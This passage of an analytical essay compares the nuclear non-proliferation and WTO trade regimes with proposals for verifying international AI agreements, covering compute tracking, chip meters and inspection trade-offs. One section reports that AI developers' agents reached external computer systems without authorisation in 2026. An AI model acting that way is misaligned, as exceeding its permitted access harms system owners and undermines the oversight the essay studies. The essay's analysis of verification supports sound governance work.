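North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement until 1992, years after the deadline. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, and only about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended.

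Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea shut down its plutonium plant in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the shutdown until the deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately, arguing that only one day remained on its earlier withdrawal notice. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

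Detection worked well in North Korea, where inspectors caught a false declaration within months of arriving, but enforcement did not. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in both 1993 and 2003, and the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. China was reluctant to punish its neighbour, and South Korea's capital lies within range of North Korean artillery. The 1994 deal may have delayed the bomb by several years, but it was a bargain between two governments that used the IAEA's inspectors, and the treaty alone had not produced it. ABC Color's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that the weapons programme continues in defiance of the Council.

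### Iran from agreement to war

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after investigations into undeclared nuclear work. All five permanent members then supported a series of sanctions resolutions. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal that capped its enrichment at 3.67 percent, limited its stockpile and added inspections, and the Council suspended the sanctions. Checking the deal and applying Iran's Additional Protocol cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions (IAEA 2025).

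The deal included an unusual provision to get around the veto. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. The provision was due to expire in October 2025.

In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and described its steps as a response to the other side's breach. This exchange resembles tit-for-tat, but neither side found a way back to cooperation. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

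Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further work to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. If no uranium-235 is lost, enriching to 5 percent leaves about 133 of the unwanted atoms, 20 percent leaves 28 and 60 percent leaves 5. Reaching 90 percent means removing only 4 more. Other countries therefore have much less time to respond when a country starts at 60 percent.

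Inspectors had meanwhile found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that Iran had not explained them credibly, as UN News (2025) reported. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions before it expired, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force.

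An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspectors could return, but Iran ended it in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA once more stopped its checks. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June that could have led to diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Donald Trump declared the memorandum over.

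On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says action by the Council is unlikely for that reason. The rules and the accused country were the same as in 2006, but relations among the great powers had changed. The contrast favours the realists' view of enforcement, though it is not a clean test, because by 2026 the United States had also abandoned the 2015 deal and bombed Iran.

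Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by mid-November the IAEA had regained access to only one place, the Bushehr power plant. Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material monthly, but they have not seen it since June 2025. The IAEA also does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is.

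The IAEA therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, though none of this proves that it has. Iran's ambassador argues that the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and the IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented. But the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, and by June 2026 inspectors had access only to those at Bushehr. The bombing may have set back Iran's capacity to build a weapon, but it also deprived the nuclear regime of much of its information about what remained. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors offers little protection from attack.

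### A permanent treaty and temporary limits

The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. This removed the risk of collapse at renewal, but it also meant that countries without nuclear weapons could no longer make each extension depend on progress towards disarmament. In return they got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

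Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the 2026 text failed even after negotiators removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for new American–Russian talks.

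When a conference fails, every legal duty stays in place. The members also failed to agree in 2005 but succeeded five years later, so one deadlock is a poor predictor of collapse, though three in a row are more worrying. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

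Limits on the American and Russian arsenals have been less durable. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, in 2019, a treaty banning medium-range missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

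New START therefore stopped working as an inspection system almost six years before it ended. The fixed term was only part of the problem, since two governments that wanted to keep the limits could have negotiated a new treaty in time. But it meant that the limits would lapse if the governments did nothing, whereas the NPT continues until its members leave.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 at its peak in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The most obvious cause is the end of the Cold War. None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has given up its weapons, and some are now adding to them, so countries that see disarmament as what they were promised under the bargain have grounds for complaint.

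### Why so few countries have the bomb

President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea, and three countries that never joined the treaty (India, Pakistan and Israel). Kennedy's forecast was a warning rather than an estimate of what would happen without a treaty, so the difference between it and today's total does not measure the treaty's effect. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical estimate, discussed earlier, suggests that ratifying the treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

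Pressure and protection from the superpowers explain some important cases of restraint. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was still trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, and dropped the purchase only after the United States put their wider relationship at risk. American guarantees also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and the Soviet Union kept tight control of nuclear fuel in Eastern Europe. The superpowers also cooperated in 1977, when the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site and alerted Washington. Joint pressure led South Africa to abandon the site, though it still went on to build six bombs.

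Cost and difficulty probably stopped some weaker programmes. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from a smuggling network but had made little progress when it gave up in 2003. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being poor, however, so expense alone does not stop a determined government.

Most countries have never tried to build a bomb, and some that considered it lost interest. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's facilities in the early 1990s, before either joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its weapons as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined afterwards. In these cases restraint led to membership, not the reverse. But interest in the bomb can return. Sada El-Balad's *الاتفاق الأخير مع إيران يثبت أنه لا غنى عن الحوار* reports Grossi saying in September 2025 that some countries with good records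 under the treaty were openly debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

These explanations partly depend on each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that foreign governments would notice 20 percent of secret programmes without inspections and 50 percent with them, and that pressure stops 60 percent of those they notice. Inspections and pressure together then stop 30 percent of programmes. Without inspections the share stopped falls to 12 percent, a loss of 18 points, and without pressure it falls to zero, a loss of 30. The two losses add up to 48 points, more than the 30 percent of programmes that were stopped in the first place.

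The history of one regime can disprove some sweeping claims. Governments have let foreign inspectors into sensitive industries for decades, so sovereignty does not rule out inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived Iraq's cheating and North Korea's exit, so a serious breach need not destroy a regime. But we cannot observe how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty, and the cases most useful for learning why governments gave up the bomb are few and differ in many ways. Archives can help explain individual decisions. They might show, for example, that South Korea's leaders feared losing American troops more than breaking the treaty, but they could not show how hard the United States would have pressed them if the treaty had never existed.

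## Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

IAEA inspectors check a material that is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" need something comparable to inspect, and most of them choose compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. Each of these only partly resembles a feature of nuclear material.

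### Counting chips and files

Nuclear accounting works because material can only be in one place at a time. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the inspectors' total comes up 8 kg short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. If they found a prohibited model after its training, they could delete the file but could not be sure that no other copy existed. Inspectors under an AI agreement therefore have to catch a prohibited training run before it finishes.

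Chips are easier to count than files, but an operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a prohibited model the next, without moving them. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

Even finding the chips would be a large task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million have other owners, some of them unknown. The large data centres Epoch identified house only about 15 percent of the total. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be 0.05 percent of the world's stock.

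Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that the IAEA has the same difficulty. Ten bombs' worth of material is an even smaller share of what it safeguards, and its inspections are still useful. Epoch worked largely from public sources, whereas a treaty could require owners to declare their chips. These are fair replies about counting chips, but they do not address model weights that someone has already copied.

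### Inspections that reveal too much

Even if inspectors could check everything, governments might not let them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though both should prefer a deal that gives them the same outcome for less money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state can usually prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

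In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check on it. In simplified notation, a deal deters secret arming if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k,

where d is the discount factor, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, G is what the new weapon would gain the state that arms, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from arming.

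The second condition concerns the inspecting state. Let W be what it could expect from a conflict after using everything its inspectors had learned. Let N be what the other state could expect from a conflict with its new weapon, and V what it could expect without a deal. An agreement is possible only if

1 + dW − k + d[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − d).

The left side is the sum of what each state could get by openly breaking the deal, and the right side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left side is larger, no division of that value can satisfy both states.

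Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Suppose d is 0.99, which makes lasting peace worth 100 points. Each state expects 45 points from a conflict, but the new weapon would raise that to 95 for one state. A state loses 0.45 points for each round in which it tries to arm.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds each round | Lowest chance of detection that deters it | Most that inspections can add to the inspecting state's 45 points |
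|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 5.5 |
| 15% | 65% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 94% | 0.5 |

The figures in the second column hold only if inspectors learn nothing of military value, and any leak raises them. The faster a state can arm, the closer inspections have to be and the less they can be allowed to reveal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

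Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure indicates how much the cases matter, but not how often this trade-off prevented a deal.

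The trade-off gets worse if the prohibited item is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products or located among other secrets. Frontier AI's main difficulty here is secrecy rather than size, since a cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

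The most promising reply is monitoring equipment that might confirm a run stayed below a limit without disclosing anything else, and let the inspected country check what information left the site. Daley thinks this is worth developing but says it is still conjecture whether it would work against a state. Better analysis could make the problem worse, because records that look harmless today might reveal a laboratory's research schedule once somebody combines them with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected country would then restrict access, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

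Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that governments could keep military and intelligence work out of the data centres that foreigners inspect, because inspections of civilian companies with no role in national security expose less. Governments would still have to show that their separate military sites were not training prohibited models.

### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they ask two questions that are more precise than whether a technology is dual-use.

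The first question is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be turned into the other. The second is how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, and inspecting them exposes more unrelated secrets.

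| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspections needed but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Limits that states can check from outside or with restricted inspections: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones after 2006, biotechnology after 1953 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors sent by the IAEA would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they didn't mention any wider security risk. The fact that inspections revealed so little else helps explain why countries accepted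 intrusive ones.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies in 29 episodes and report strong support for their theory in 23. But the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, which states may simply have had little interest in limiting.

They place AI in the dead zone because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and because AI is becoming part of many other products and weapons. They conclude that traditional arms control for military AI faces insurmountable problems. They suggest that states limit harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, but others could then respond only after the damage is done.

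This conclusion is strongest for agreements that ban military AI and permit civilian AI. If an agreement instead capped the size of all training runs, inspectors would not need to distinguish military runs from civilian ones, because any run above the cap would be illegal. But the world would lose the civilian benefits of larger runs, and inspectors would still see things that governments want to hide.

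Technologies can also become easier or harder to limit by agreement. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same launch pads in the early 1960s, and the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, which American intelligence could easily distinguish from space centres, and limits became possible. Satellites became harder to classify over the same period, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. Engineers might be able to make AI easier to limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends early work on chips that can run existing models but not train new ones.

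### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent for AI than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a less encouraging one. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001.

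Biology has much the same problem as AI. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, even though inspectors there had unusual powers. Coe and Vaynman report that the hidden work was discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

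The protocol talks faced obstacles besides the technology, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. A large civilian industry does not rule out inspections. Chemicals are just as common in the economy, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their secrets. Vaynman and Volpe attribute part of the difference to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, which meant that inspections revealed little about other forces. AI is likely to have a much broader military role.

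Frontier AI training is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because it still needs far more equipment than a small laboratory does. But the Biological Weapons Convention has remained in force for more than fifty years without a way to check compliance, so an AI agreement could also last that long and provide little assurance that its members comply.

### Private developers and the number of actors

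Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies develop most frontier AI, which makes it harder for even a willing government to comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that private ownership could also be an advantage. States often break treaties, but companies cannot break the law so freely, and even countries with no comparable companies have imposed billion-dollar fines on Google. The advantage may not last, because governments may take closer control of AI developers once they see how powerful the technology is.

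Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, defended the nuclear comparison in July 2026. He points out that leading companies already voluntarily let British and American government institutes test their models, and that wider testing would give the companies a credential in other markets. He also compares today's concentration of AI in the United States and China with the situation in 1953, when agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible, though the IAEA began work four years later.

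The comparison with 1953 leaves out that the superpowers created an agency that mainly inspected other countries and kept their own weapons programmes outside it. An AI body that inspected frontier developers would inspect the two leading powers first. The voluntary tests are a better precedent for expert assessment than for verification, because a company that chooses which models to submit has not shown that it has no others.

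The number of actors also depends on which activity an agreement covers. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, partly because AI has so many users and fits into so many systems. His objection is strong against controlling everyone who uses AI but weaker against controlling frontier training, which only a few organisations can afford. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, controlling those few organisations no longer limits who can use that model.

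### How quickly limits age

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. Limits on compute go out of date much faster. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be a sixteenth of the frontier level two years later. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a model faces extra duties, does not adjust automatically.

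Raising the threshold would keep pace with the most advanced models but could let through models previously considered dangerous. Lowering it would account for better algorithms but would bring in more developers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer that started with 1 percent of the leader's computing power and quadrupled it each year could match the leader's current model in less than two years. Many others would not need to train a model from scratch, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models.

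Better algorithms also make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 of these chips today, then at the same rate of progress it would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years.

A pause creates a further problem if factories keep making chips. In Gan's model (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), more computing power lets a country that secretly resumes development reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one example, states could sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism suggests that a pause should also restrict the supply of chips. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and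 Barten compared would cap chip production.

Supporters of compute limits can reply that governments could review the thresholds regularly, and that tracking every advanced chip would work at any threshold. Both measures would help, but neither would deal with the gains from giving a model more computing power when it answers questions. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run.

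### What inspectors could check

Recent studies agree that states could eventually verify some limits, but most of the tools are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, provided they have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate. It also concludes that the vast majority of the methods it examined need years of research before states can use them.

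*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks: features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table combines the paper's assessment with Ansari's ratings of hardware methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
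|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Does not cover privately run data centres |
| Monitoring a site's electricity | Whether it is running many chips | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot alone tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that classifies computing work | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with cooperative operators | Little testing against deliberate evasion |
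| Network taps and sensors beside chips | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Needs research, but some versions could fit existing chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | No working prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations or hidden sites | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how loyal the insiders are |
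| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If work on chip meters began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari finds more generally that the methods a treaty among many states would need most are the least mature.

High accuracy in tests can also overstate how reliably inspectors could identify violators. Software that classifies computing work has reached 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated. Suppose it is wrong 5 percent of the time on every kind of work, and 10 of 1,000 clusters are secretly training a model. It would flag nine or ten of those clusters, but also about 50 innocent ones, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

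Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If six independent layers each have a 30 percent chance of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. If a hidden site escapes the three technical layers, only the three that rely on people and intelligence remain, and the chance falls to 66 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is likely to be the first part of verification to fail as the necessary hardware shrinks. They think monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would remain feasible for longer.

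States could verify a shutdown of AI chips sooner than they could verify a rule that allowed most uses. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors who could not establish what chips were doing would have them switched off and keep checking that they stayed off. This would avoid some of the unsolved problems, but countries would lose the services those chips provide. Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check them and warns that studying these methods could also help evaders.

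### Breaches that no government intended

Plutonium does not leave a store unless somebody moves it, but in 2026 AI developers' own agents reached external computer systems without authorisation. A government could sign an agreement forbidding this, pass the necessary laws and supervise its companies honestly, and still be in breach because a company failed to contain its system.

Even a small failure rate would cause trouble over many tests. If each of 1,000 independent tests had a 0.1 percent chance of an unauthorised intrusion, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 63 percent. A rival that thought the intrusion was deliberate might retaliate, and the two governments could begin the cycle of misread moves that makes tit-for-tat fragile.

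This kind of breach fits the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes, who blamed poor compliance on a lack of capacity. Sanctions cannot enable a company to control a system that nobody yet knows how to control. Technical help, shared incident reports and better containment are more useful. But penalties may still be appropriate when companies or governments ignore known risks, since a company that knows its containment is unreliable can postpone a test, and a government can require it to.

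An agreement could require governments to report an incident promptly, contain it and let outsiders investigate. A state might claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and inspectors may be unable to prove its intent. But they could check whether it reported the incident before others found it, stopped the system and corrected the fault. Repeated accidents that all benefited the same government would be harder to excuse.

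### Weapons without a substitute

Unintended breaches matter only if the major powers accept limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers have never clearly accepted limits on a powerful weapon that had no substitute, and this holds up well for complete bans. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but both kept longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft. Countries that gave up chemical weapons also had other ways to fight.

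The argument about substitutes is less convincing for partial limits. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. Battleships were then the main measure of naval strength, and no navy had a proven replacement. But each power kept a large fleet, and the system broke down in the 1930s after Japan left it. Coe and Vaynman attribute the initial success to how easily spies could verify the limits, which suggests that ease of checking mattered as well as the lack of a substitute.

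A cap that let the leading powers keep their existing AI systems would be more like the naval treaties than like a ban. But a battleship took years to build in a visible shipyard, whereas a new AI system can run on the same equipment as a civilian service. The naval treaties therefore weaken the claim that such limits are impossible, but they give little reason to expect an AI cap to last.

### What still carries over

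The strongest remaining similarity with the nuclear regime is that AI chip production depends on a small group of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

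Tracking new chips would not find the millions already sold, and chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that control through suppliers depends on countries such as China not developing their own production. Ansari warns that by the time hardware controls are developed, manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough to make them practical.

The IAEA's standard for seals also applies to AI chips. The seals reveal tampering but do not prevent it, and Ansari recommends the same standard for chips because protection that no state could defeat is probably unattainable. Cameras like the IAEA's could also watch chips that a country had agreed to switch off.

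Nuclear history also shows the value of testing methods before governments commit to a position. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley suggests much shorter rounds of joint testing for AI, which could begin unofficially. Tests could show how large an undeclared training run inspectors would probably miss, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a full nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions.

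## The trade regime and where the comparison fails for AI

The trade regime needs far fewer inspectors than the nuclear one because exporters usually notice when a foreign government shuts them out. They complain to their own government, which can close part of its market in return. Trade and finance were the only fields where the pooled studies consistently found that treaties had their intended effects. Some AI proposals therefore use the same penalty, loss of market access, to enforce safety rules.

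### How the rules make reciprocity work

Each WTO member has a list of tariff bindings, which are ceilings on the tariff it may charge for each product. A country that has bound its bicycle tariff at 10 percent can charge 6 percent. To charge 15 percent, it has to offer its main suppliers something in return, and if the two sides cannot agree, the suppliers may withdraw concessions of equal value.

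Most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment requires a country to extend any concession it gives one member to all the others. If Japan persuades the country to cut its bicycle tariff to 5 percent, the same rate applies to South Korean bicycles. The rule also protects Japan's gain, because the country cannot later offer South Korea 2 percent and keep Japan's rate at 5 percent. Free-trade areas and preferences for poor countries are the main exceptions.

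A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can demand a panel, usually of three experts. Until 2019, either side could appeal the panel's ruling to a standing seven-person Appellate Body. Under GATT, the losing government could block a ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once in nearly five decades. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, objects.

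If the loser still does not comply, the winner can ask to suspend trade concessions to it. The retaliation may not exceed the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. This limit means that retaliation will not deter every breach. If a trade barrier benefits the government that imposes it by 5 points and harms its partner by 3, that government can accept 3 points of retaliation and still be 2 ahead. But the limit helps prevent escalation, because both sides know how far the response can go.

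### A dispute over meat labels

From March 2009, most American food shops had to tell customers which country their beef and pork came from. Slaughterhouses had to keep Canadian and Mexican animals apart from American ones, which made the foreign animals more expensive to process. Canada and Mexico complained that this discriminated against their farmers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* reports that a panel ruled against the United States in November 2011 and that the Appellate Body upheld the finding of discrimination in June 2012. The United States responded by revising its rule to require even more detailed labels. It lost again in 2014 and, on appeal, in May 2015. Canada and Mexico then asked to retaliate against about $3 billion of American exports a year.

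The arbitrators defined the harm as the fall in the value of exports:

harm = P₁Q₁ − P₂Q₂,

where P₁ and Q₁ are the price and quantity that would have prevailed without the rule, and P₂ and Q₂ are those with it. Suppose farmers would have exported a million animals at $1,000 each, but under the rule they export 700,000 at $900. The value falls from $1 billion to $630 million, so their government may retaliate against $370 million of trade a year. Canada also wanted to count the lower prices that its farmers received at home. If they sold two million animals there, a $100 drop in price would add another $200 million. The arbitrators refused to include this. They allowed Canada $781 million a year and Mexico $228 million, about a third of what the two had requested.

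Nobody can observe P₁ and Q₁, just as nobody in the cod example could observe what the catch would have been without the treaty. The rule also took effect during a deep recession, which reduced trade in almost everything. Some trade scholars consider the award implausibly large, since American imports of cattle and pigs had never exceeded $2.5 billion a year before the rule. The award still settled the matter, because WTO members agree in advance to treat the arbitrators' figure as final.

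The award came on 7 December 2015. Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork on 18 December, three days before the WTO formally authorised the retaliation, and Canada and Mexico never used it. American meat associations had called for repeal, as The National Provisioner reported, and the House of Representatives had voted for it in June, so the threat strengthened one side of an existing domestic argument.

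It also took seven years, and WTO retaliation covers only future harm. If exports had fallen by the amount of the award every year the rule was in force, farmers would have lost nearly $7 billion without compensation.

### Escape clauses and national security

Governments can lawfully suspend a trade concession when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. Trade lawyers call this a safeguard, a term unrelated to the IAEA's safeguards. President George W. Bush used it in March 2002 to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel for three years. The Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that the tariffs did not meet the conditions for a safeguard. The European Union was ready to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the tariffs in December. He said they had achieved their purpose, so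 the threat of retaliation may not have been his only reason.

The security exception requires much less of a government. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or an emergency in international relations, and the member owes nothing in return. In 1975 Sweden justified quotas on imported shoes on security grounds, arguing that it would need its own shoe industry in a crisis.

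WTO panels have since tried to set some limits. In 2019 a panel held that it could examine whether an emergency existed, and found that one did between Russia and Ukraine. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that security justified the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its security, and kept the tariffs. That same month, China complained to the WTO about American restrictions on advanced chips, and the United States gave the same answer. The United States thus already treats trade in the most important AI hardware as a matter of national security, where the trade regime has the least influence over a major power.

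### Has the regime increased trade?

For decades most economists assumed that it had. Andrew Rose tested the assumption in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), using data on 175 countries over fifty years. He compared actual trade with the predictions of the kind of model that Gray later used for trade organisations. In simplified form,

ln(trade) = a + b × ln(combined size of the economies) − c × ln(distance) + gM + other influences,

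where M is 1 if both countries are members and 0 otherwise. If g were 0.4, two members would trade about 49 percent more than similar outsiders, because e^0.4 is 1.49. In Rose's main results, g was close to zero.

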